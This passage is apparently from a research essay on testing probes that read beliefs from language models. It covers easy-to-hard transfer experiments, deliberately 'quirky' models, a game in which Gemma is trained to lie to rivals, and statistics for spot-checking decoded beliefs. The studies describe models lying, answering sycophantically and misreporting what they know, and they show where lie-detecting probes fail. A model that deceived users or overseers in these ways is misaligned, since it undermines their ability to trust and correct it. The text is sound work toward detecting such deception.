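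Backup systems complicate the scheme further. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been erased, because the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Similarly, if engineers used a second probe to catch a failing bridge whenever the first probe's warning was erased, the bridge would survive and the first probe's warning would count as wrong. To learn what would happen with no warning at all, the authority would have to switch off the backup too, since otherwise it would learn only how often bridges fail despite the backup.

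*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. People still receive every real warning, so no real event tests what the model predicts would happen without one. An authority could instead erase real warnings only where little is at stake, such as for footbridges that are about to close anyway. Warnings about major bridges would then have no chance of being erased, so overlap would fail for them, and weighting the footbridge results could not correct for that.

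## Tests that hide the answers to hard questions

Weighting the checked cases differently can't make up for a kind of case that nobody ever checks. Researchers can still simulate the problem by collecting questions whose answers they already know, training a decoder only on the easy ones, and scoring it on the hard ones, which stand in for the uncheckable cases. Probes often do well in these tests, but the results vary widely between kinds of question. In one experiment, a probe that was perfect on cases resembling its training data ranked the others in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order.

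### Filling in the last cell

Christiano proposed experiments of this kind in a 2021 post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. His example is a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text without a large collection of translations. To predict French well, it has to learn a lot about what French sentences mean. Its developers then train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar against a textbook and answers about definitions against a dictionary, but they cannot check answers about tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad.

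| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| It gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| It gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

The ticks show what training has selected for. The experiment tests whether a model trained on the other categories also does well on tone. Bilingual people can mark all three columns, so the researchers withhold the marks for tone during training and use them only at the end. Christiano recommends comparing two models on the same category, one trained with that category and one without. Comparing a single model's scores on tone and grammar would be less useful, because tone may be harder.

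The middle row is there because Christiano guessed that training on two categories alone would not work. Someone who can't judge tone can still tell that "en colère means angry" doesn't answer a question about the author's mood. Penalising such answers leaves models that either answer truthfully about tone or make up convincing answers. Since training already requires accurate answers about grammar and definitions, answering truthfully everywhere may be the easiest behaviour for the model to learn.

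In the situation that worries Christiano, the columns would be questions that people can answer quickly, those they can answer with careful thought, those where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and those people never get right. Only a few large jumps separate these categories, so he wanted experiments with three to five categories instead of a thousand similar ones.

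He had two doubts about the analogy. Language models are trained on text with many honest explanations of French and few convincing bluffs about it, so a model might answer honestly about tone for a reason that doesn't apply to subjects no human understands. A better test would use a model that plays StarCraft or Go but has read nothing about the game. He was also unsure whether grammar and tone differ in the way that answerable and unanswerable questions do, though he thought that experiments with many different splits could show which differences matter.

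Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result on translation at roughly 50%. He considered models learning to tell people what they want to hear, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault example, the more serious problem in the long run, but he did not expect models like GPT-3 to do this. A model of that generation could therefore have passed the test because it was too weak to fail in this way.

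### Alice tells the truth and Bob does not

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test of this kind for probes. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears. Eight base models and 12 sets of true-or-false questions gave them 96 such models. Bob's errors follow a rule that a careless person might use, as in these four datasets:

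| Question | Bob's rule | What makes a case hard | Gap recovered by the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | A small population | 0.92 |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | An evaluation with Pythia models | 0.92 |
| Is this sum correct? | Is the first digit one too high? | Large numbers | 0.81 |
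| Is this the answer to the science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | An evaluation with Pythia models | 0.40 |

The researchers classed the easiest quarter of the questions in each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can label only simple cases where they know the model is truthful, but want to use the probe on hard cases where it may not be.

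In Alice's prompts, the model is about to write the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model will write. The two differ in Bob's prompts. There, probes on the middle layers mostly kept reporting the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes reported what the model would write. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on the easy questions. This rule needs no labels for the hard questions, so it can also be used when nobody can check the answers.

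They scored each probe by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts and tested on her hard questions. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The formula has the same form as the share that Garg recommends reporting. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so the probe recovered 75% of the gap (calculated before rounding). When the same kind of probe was trained on Alice's questions of all difficulties, it recovered 89% in Bob's prompts, so most of the gap was still recovered after the change from truthful to untruthful prompts. The change from easy to hard questions lowered the share by a further 14 points.

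The ratio becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. On a dataset about capital cities, they were 0.89 and 0.93, and the best probe had a PGR of −1.03 even though its AUROC was only about 0.04 below the floor. On a dataset about authors, where both were 0.64, the PGR was −2.76. Mallen and colleagues reduced the effect on the overall figure by averaging the AUROCs before taking the ratio.

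Excluding those two datasets, and a third whose easy questions all had the same label, leaves nine. The best probe's PGR on them ranges from 0.40 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. A standard 95% prediction interval for the PGR on a tenth dataset from the same collection would run from about 0.3 to beyond 1. Each dataset contains up to 1,000 test questions, but adding more to an existing dataset, such as the one about hemispheres, would hardly narrow that interval, because the sample size for predicting results on a new kind of question is the number of datasets.

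A probe's score on the easy questions was also a poor guide to its score on the hard ones. Some probes trained with labels did very well on Alice's easy questions but badly on Bob's hard ones, depending on the model and layer. This gap matters to anyone relying on a spot check, and it appeared even though the subject and form of the questions stayed the same.

### Training on the hard questions without labels

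A decoder that needs no labels could train directly on the hard questions. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, tries to do this by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives them probabilities p and p′, training minimises the average of

(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. But a probe can satisfy both terms by tracking whether a character in the prompt would agree with the statement, because the character's agreement, like truth, flips when the statement is negated.

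CCS and a related method each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the data, including the hard questions, the figures fell to 15% and 36%. The supposed advantage of these methods is that they can use unlabelled cases, but here the added cases made them worse. This may be because the full data include Bob's prompts, where Bob's rule is another property that flips.

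Unsupervised methods have improved since then. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels, both on questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to school math problems.

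In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such results come from unusually convenient datasets. In these, truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples, half the answers are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these properties and tested a range of methods that used either no labels or labels only on easy questions. None of the methods performed reliably well on these datasets.

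One of their tests used political claims from a fact-checking website, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, almost every method produced answers that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts. One of these methods was a probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, which contain no politics. In another test, the researchers added a sentence in which a character agrees with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The added agreement probably had a larger effect because the models represent a person's agreement more prominently than grammar.

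The probe trained on number comparisons was much better at telling harmless computer commands from malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all the unlabelled commands were harmless, but this did not affect the probe because it was not trained on them. The same training can therefore transfer well in one model and poorly in another, and nobody could find this out without labelled malicious commands.

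### An easy version can have a shortcut

A model may be able to solve an easy task with a method that doesn't work on a hard one. Poulis and colleagues tested their truth probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and on longer versions with five cities. With two cities, a model can check each one and combine the results without counting. On the five-city statements, a probe trained on the two-city ones had an AUROC of 0.57, where chance is 0.5, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations contained usable information about the harder statements, but the probe trained on the easier ones picked up little of it.

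The same thing happened with arithmetic, where probes trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three. The harder statements are also longer, so Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length was part of the problem. But real hard cases are likely to differ from easy ones in incidental ways like this too.

Transfer sometimes works better than direct training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. A probe trained on the target questions is therefore not always a true ceiling. It may pick up quirks of a mixed set of questions, which training on clean, simple statements would help it avoid. Compared with the city-counting result, this suggests that an unfamiliar subject may be less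 of an obstacle than a question the model has to work out, though the two studies differ too much to settle this.

### Lies unlike those in training

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) varied the kind of truth rather than the difficulty, using statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. For Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind had AUROCs above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

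The researchers then added two kinds of lie. For the first, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted *true* statements as lies in this case, because the user expects false ones. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two datasets, which is close to guessing.

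In the opposite direction, the probe trained on the dishonest-person examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The labels partly explain this reversal. They treat true statements as lies, so a probe that learned literal truth from them would rank ordinary statements backwards and score near 0, while one that learned a general sign of honesty would score near 1. The actual score was in between, so the probe had probably learned a mixture of the two, which could not be detected from its near-perfect score on its own kind of example.

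A single probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some directions that mark truth in general and others that mark it for only one kind of statement, and that training a probe on a single kind tends to find a blend of the two. They recommend training on examples as diverse as possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed" and that a probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

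They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98). It compares the weights of two probes and gives more importance to directions in which the activations vary a lot. But one of the probes has to be trained on the target cases with their correct labels, so researchers can't calculate the measure for cases they can't check.

Later training can also widen the gap. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the version its developers had turned into a chat assistant. A company would therefore have to retest its probe after training a model further, even if the questions stayed the same.

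### Two targets that agree on every training case

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can be right on every checked case and wrong on almost all the others. In a simple game, the instructions give the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading which letter comes next.

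| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers can label only the conversations with allies. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical in all of them, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More conversations with allies would not help, and neither would checking the probe on a held-out sample of them. In conversations with rivals, the two targets are opposites, so any score that ranks one correctly ranks the other backwards:

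AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. Across three training runs, a final-layer probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when tested on conversations with rivals. By the equation above, its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the secret bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the bit.

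The first probe did not have to fail. At earlier layers, probes trained on allies also read the bit correctly, as they did at the middle layers in Mallen and colleagues' work. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the bit, the final-layer probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Aliasing means that the training cases don't determine the probe's target, which instead depends on details that the checked cases don't reveal.

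In a second experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. For one wording, he compared a new probe, trained on conversations with that wording, with an older probe trained on another wording. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. A spot check limited to allies would have missed this difference.

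The proposed remedy is to include training cases where the candidate targets disagree, as in the second Gemma probe's training set. That set also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the targets. A more serious limitation, which Jayabahu acknowledges, is that the remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which people who have never caught a model lying don't have.

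The game is also easier than most real problems because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of user in this version was at chance up to layer 16 but reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers, so those layers contained the result of the comparison. However, probes trained on stated bits had an AUROC as low as 0.282 when applied to bits the model had to work out. The model lied to rivals only 23.5% of the time in this test, so it isn't a clean repeat of the main result. Still, it suggests that a probe trained on plainly stated facts may fail on facts a model has inferred.

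### The experimenter chooses the gap

Each of these experiments measures how well a probe transfers from one kind of case to another, such as from large cities to small ones or from allies to rivals. The experimenter chose the second kind partly because its answers were available. High-stakes cases are uncheckable for other reasons. Somebody may be hiding the facts, the outcome may be decades away, or no expert may understand the question. A probe that transfers from cities with a million people to cities with a thousand has not been tested under any of these conditions.

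The 2026 paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses the same problem for AI systems that do safety research. Developers might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then design new ones well. If they can't evaluate its designs, they can't directly measure whether the training carried over. The paper describes two ways forward. Researchers can understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they can get better at evaluating the hard task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge. Tests with hidden answers help with the first only if researchers learn which differences between the training tasks and the hard task make transfer fail.

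A more realistic test would take its hard cases from questions that people could not check at first but later could. To test a probe for accounting fraud, for example, researchers could collect companies whose frauds took years to come out and companies that a later, very thorough investigation cleared. They would train the probe only on what auditors could establish quickly at the time, including the auditors' mistakes, and use the later findings only for the final score. In Christiano's terms, this holds out the questions where careful people go wrong but a thorough analysis succeeds, and uses them as a stand-in for those that people never get right. The model's training text would have to end before the frauds became public, because otherwise the probe might detect the model's memory of the scandal. Even then, the test would include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed.

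Tests should also give the model a realistic reason to answer falsely. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to make Bob's errors by slightly adjusting its weights, which may have left its knowledge largely intact. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's PGR fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on the models they compared. The drop was modest, but a model trained at length to satisfy reviewers might change more. On Mistral 7B, asking the questions in many different forms also lowered the average PGR over all methods from 0.63 to 0.41, although the best method lost only 0.04.

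It would also help to arrange the questions in several levels of difficulty and train on the easiest. If accuracy held steady over four levels, that would be some reason to expect it to hold at a fifth. If it fell at each level, researchers could at least measure how fast. A sudden drop, like the one between two cities and five, would be the most useful finding, because researchers could look for what changed there. They would have to choose the layer and the method before looking at any of the hidden answers, or the final score would be too high for the same reason as in a backtest.

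### Whether the model already has the answer

Optimists about this approach reply that the gap matters less than it seems, because a case that is hard for people to check may not be hard for the model. If the model represents the answers to both easy and hard questions, the probe only has to find where those answers are represented, without learning anything new about the hard questions. Christiano makes the same assumption in the top row of his grid, where the model already uses information about tone to predict text.

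There is good evidence that the information is often present. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it recovered 98% of the gap, so the models represented the truth almost as clearly when they were about to contradict it. Two other probes support the same conclusion: the one Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of truth, and Jayabahu's for both kinds of user. PGR also rose with the capability of the base model, so transfer from easy to hard questions may improve as models do. Christiano was wary of relying on that improvement. His experiments use subjects that the model has already mastered, so if its honesty fails to carry over there, he saw little reason to expect greater capability alone to change that.

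Apart from the trend with capability, this evidence comes from probes trained on labelled examples of the hard or untruthful cases. It shows that a suitable probe exists, but someone whose cases can't be checked has to find that probe using easy cases alone. The gap between Poulis and colleagues' two scores, 0.82 and 0.57, measures this difference for one task. The model also may not use an answer that a probe can read from its activations. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations along the direction that revealed the secret bit, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

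The reply also depends on the model having worked out the answer. That is plausible when the question is which hemisphere a small city is in, since the model may have read about the city many times. It is much less plausible for a fraud that has left no trace in anything the model has seen. A probe gives a score in either case. Canavan and colleagues tested whether scores would be less confident for statements that are neither true nor false, by mixing political opinions with solutions to mathematics problems. Some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8. But the mathematics solutions accounted for less than 60% of the variation in these methods' scores, so the scores were nearly as confident for the opinions.

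## Choosing which beliefs to check and how many

Tests with hidden answers show how a probe can fail, but someone about to rely on a probe needs its error rate on the beliefs they will use. Suppose a company has 10,000 decoded beliefs and can afford to check a few hundred. Checking a random sample of that size measures common errors fairly well, and recent statistical methods can get somewhat more information from the same checks. These checks cannot show that errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000, and they don't measure errors in kinds of belief that nobody can check. If most of the stakes depend on those kinds of belief, a few very expensive investigations will usually be worth more than thousands of cheap checks.

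### The procedure

Many of the distortions in backtests and audits come from choices that people make after they know some of the outcomes. A spot check can avoid most of them if the testers make those choices first:

1. List every decoded belief that the result is supposed to cover.
2. Record each belief and its probability, along with the versions of the model and the probe, and time-stamp the record before anyone knows an outcome. An outside party can hold a copy, so that nobody can quietly change it.
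3. Group the beliefs by how much harm an error would do and by how much a check would cost.
4. Draw beliefs from each group at random, with known probabilities, so that weighting can correct for uneven sampling.
5. Before the draw, fix the rule of resolution: which source or investigator decides, by what date, and what counts as true. The date should be one by which either answer could be known, because questions that resolve early tend to resolve one way. The investigators should not see the probe's reading.
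6. Report what happened to every belief drawn, including those that never resolved.

The last step can change the result considerably. Suppose the company draws 300 beliefs and finds 6 errors, but 15 cases never resolve. Leaving those out gives an error rate of 6/285, or 2.1%. The rate in the full sample would be 2% if all 15 were right and 7% if all 15 were wrong. Readers can calculate this range only if the company reports the 15 unresolved cases. Those cases may well have a higher error rate than the rest, since claims are often hard to settle because somebody has tried to hide the facts.

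### What a clean record proves

Suppose n random checks find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Random checks, all without error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
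| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single error in 300 checks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a bound of 1% takes 460 checks without an error.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 5% of the beliefs are high-stakes, a random spot check of 300 will include only about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 bounds the error rate for high-stakes beliefs only at 18%. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a probe with no errors in 300 checks may be wrong 1 time in 200 or 1 time in a million.

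*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. A count of zero false beliefs likewise depends on how thoroughly investigators can detect them. If they notice only 80% of false beliefs, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), so 300 checks that find no false beliefs establish an error rate below 1.25% instead of 1%. If they share the probe's blind spots and never notice a certain kind of error, no number of checks can bound how often it occurs.

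### A million years of testing

For some uses, even 1 error in 10,000 would be far too many. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered this problem at NASA for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. A typical requirement was a one in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and a decent estimate of the rate needs several failures. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that testers can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability.

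Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, both of which have counterparts for probes. In the first, programmers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A company that retrains its probe after each error has a similar problem, because it ran its past checks on earlier versions of the probe.

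The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But the versions might share a fault that makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably miss this fault, and the testers would believe the system is hundreds of times safer than it is. Independence is a poor assumption. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

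If two probes are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 belief in 10,000. But probes fitted to similar labels on the same model are unlikely to have independent errors. Showing that both are wrong this rarely would take about 30,000 checks without a joint error, the same number of error-free checks needed to show that a single probe is wrong this rarely.

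An exception is a program that can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a program that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. The number of tests that can be run is therefore what matters. Reading a belief with a probe takes almost no effort, but decoded beliefs are hard to test in large numbers because an expert may need weeks to find out whether a reading is right. At $1,000 each, 30,000 investigations would cost $30 million.

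### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expensive labels

A company can often get a rough opinion on every belief, for example from a language model with web search. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines such opinions with a small number of expert findings. Let y be 1 if experts find a belief false, and let f be 1 if the cheap judge calls it false. Experts check n random beliefs, and the judge assesses those and the N others. The estimated error rate is

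(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y),

where the first sum covers the unchecked beliefs and the second the checked ones. The first term is the error rate according to the judge, and the second measures how far the judge is off.

Suppose experts check 300 of the 10,000 beliefs and find 30 of them false:

| | Experts find it false | Experts find it true |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge calls it false** | 24 | 12 |
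| **Judge calls it true** | 6 | 258 |

The judge calls 36 of the 300 false, or 12%, when the right figure is 10%, so it overstates the error rate by 2 percentage points. Among the other 9,700 beliefs, it calls 13% false. The corrected estimate is 13% − 2%, or 11%. Its 95% interval is

± 1.96 √(Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N).

With variances of 0.060 and 0.113, the margin of error is ±2.8 percentage points. The experts' findings alone would give an estimate of 10% ± 3.4 points, and the company would need about 430 expert checks to narrow the margin to ±2.8 points.

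The judge can also make the estimate worse. If its errors are frequent, f − y varies more than y does, and the interval becomes wider than it would have been without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean of y + λ (mean of f on unchecked beliefs − mean of f on checked beliefs),

λ = Cov(f, y) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the example, λ is 0.62 and the estimate is 10.6% ± 2.5 points, about as precise as 570 expert checks without a judge. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating AI output, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

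Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from expert labels alone, holds only for large samples. This is because the same few labels are used to estimate both the error rate and the quality of the judge. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between f and y exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 300. The judge in the example easily meets this requirement, with a correlation of 0.70. But if only 2% of beliefs were false, 300 checks would find about six errors, and the estimate of the judge's quality would depend on those six.

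The method reduces the number of human labels needed by a useful but rarely dramatic amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on six scientific problems. It needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, 21 instead of 35 to show that part of the Amazon had lost its forest, and 764 instead of 900 for a question about gene expression.

In its basic form, the method assumes that the checked and unchecked beliefs are random samples from the same population, and that the experts are right. The first assumption fails if some beliefs are uncheckable. The judge overstated the error rate by 2 points on beliefs that experts could check, but on facts hidden from the public record, a web search may miss almost every error. Subtracting 2 points would then move the estimate in the wrong direction.

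### Checking where errors are likely

Testers can also save effort by choosing the most informative cases. If a probe is almost certainly right about 9,000 beliefs, most checks should go to the other 1,000. But the average over the checked beliefs would then overstate the error rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, correct for this with weights. They check M of N cases one at a time, and the case they pick at step m had a chance q of being picked at that step. If L is its loss, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

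(1/M) Σ vL, where v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If every remaining belief has the same chance of being picked, all the weights are 1. With 300 checks on 10,000 beliefs, the first belief picked gets a weight of 0.13 if its chance was ten times the average, and 9.7 if its chance was a tenth of the average. The estimate is unbiased, and it varies least when the chances are proportional to the expected loss. Nobody knows the expected loss in advance, so the testers use a second model to predict it.

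Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this idea with prediction-powered inference. Each belief has its own chance π of being checked, and ξ is 1 if it is checked and 0 if not. The estimate is the average over all beliefs of

f + (y − f) ξ/π.

The best probability π of checking a belief is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on beliefs of that kind. In one experiment, choosing π this way required over 80% fewer labels than plain random sampling.

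The danger is a judge that is confidently wrong. If a belief has a π of 0.01 and experts find that the judge misread it, that one finding counts 100 times. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give an example from an opinion poll, where a poorly trained model chose whom to ask and the result was less precise than with a plain random sample. They recommend a compromise between the two, such as

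π = (1 − ρ) π(active) + ρ π(uniform),

with ρ closer to 1 the less one trusts the judge's sense of its own errors. For decoded beliefs, ρ should probably be high. The errors that matter most are the ones that look fine to a judge working from public information, and active testing would give them the lowest chance of being checked.

Results on language models are mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% on text classification. Their 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset, so it can be sensitive to investigators' mistakes. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the weights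 above did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks where models write out their answers.

They had more success when they sorted questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers varied, then drew at random within each group. Under a rule called Neyman allocation, the best number of checks in a group is proportional to N(h) × σ(h), where N(h) is the number of questions in the group and σ(h) is the standard deviation of the loss within it. They estimated σ(h) from how consistently the smaller model answered. This method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average. The resulting loss estimate is unbiased however bad the grouping is, as long as every group gets at least one check, which makes this the safest of these methods for a spot check. All of these experiments used questions with answers on file, so every case could be checked.

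### When the uncheckable beliefs carry the stakes

Every method so far depends on overlap:

P(checked | kind of case) > 0 for every kind.

In practice, the chance π that a belief is checked must also stay above some fixed minimum, because the weights 1/π grow without limit as π approaches 0. Without overlap, some kinds of belief are never checked, and any estimate for them is an extrapolation. In experiments by De-Arteaga and colleagues, two ways of training a model could perform about equally on cases with known outcomes but give quite different predictions for cases without them.

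Suppose that 95% of the company's beliefs are checkable and that 2% of those are wrong. The other 5% are uncheckable, and their error rate e could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × e,

which lies between 1.9% and 6.9%. This looks reassuring. But an error about a large loan matters more than an error about a small one, so the company should weight each belief by its stakes s, the harm that would follow if the belief were wrong and someone acted on it:

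stake-weighted error rate = Σ s × (1 if wrong, 0 if right) / Σ s.

If the uncheckable beliefs carry 90% of the stakes, and errors among the checkable ones are no more common where the stakes are higher, the stake-weighted rate is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × e,

which lies between 0.2% and 90.2%. The width of this range is exactly the share of the stakes that nobody can check. More checks on the other beliefs would make the 2% more precise, but the range would still be 90 points wide.

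A narrower range requires an assumption about e:

| Assumption about the uncheckable beliefs | Overall error rate | Stake-weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% to 6.9% | 0.2% to 90.2% |
| Wrong at least as often as checkable ones | 2.0% to 6.9% | 2.0% to 90.2% |
| Wrong at most half the time | 1.9% to 4.4% | 0.2% to 45.2% |
| Wrong at least as often, but at most five times as often | 2.0% to 2.4% | 2.0% to 9.2% |
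| Wrong equally often | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The assumption in the second row is plausible but helps little, because it raises only the lower end. The third row assumes that the probe does no worse than a coin toss. This can fail even when the probe has a perfect record on the checked cases, as Jayabahu's did before it ranked almost every unchecked case backwards. The last row assumes that whether a belief can be checked is unrelated to whether it is wrong, which is hard to believe when people are hiding some of the facts.

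The fourth row is the most useful, and researchers could gather evidence for it. If a probe's error rate rose two- to fourfold from easy to hard questions in a range of tests with hidden answers, a fivefold limit might be defensible. The limit would still be a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. With a tenfold limit, the stake-weighted rate could be as high as 18.2%.

Some decisions don't require the error rate. Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to test whether a new algorithm is more accurate than the current one when some outcomes are missing. They fill in each missing outcome in the way that favours the current algorithm, and if the new one is still more accurate, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose two probes disagree on 300 checkable beliefs and the new probe is right about 200 of them, which puts it ahead by 100. If they also disagree on 40 uncheckable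 beliefs and the old probe is right about all 40, the new one is still ahead by 60. But the average uncheckable belief in the example carries 171 times the stakes of a checkable one, so if beliefs are weighted by stakes, the 40 disagreements could outweigh the lead of 100 many times over.

### Paying for a few deep investigations

A belief may be uncheckable only because nobody has been willing to pay for the answer. If an ordinary check costs $100 and an investigation thorough enough to settle a typical high-stakes belief costs $10,000, the company could spend $330,000 on either 3,300 ordinary checks or 300 ordinary checks and 30 thorough investigations.

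The extra 3,000 ordinary checks would reduce the standard error of the 2% figure from 0.8 to 0.2 percentage points. But the checkable beliefs carry a tenth of the stakes, so the stake-weighted rate would become more precise by less than 0.1 points, and its upper limit would stay near 90%. Deep investigations of randomly chosen high-stakes beliefs have a much larger effect. If all of them find the belief to be true, the 3/n bound (in its exact form) gives these upper limits, holding the checkable error rate at 2%:

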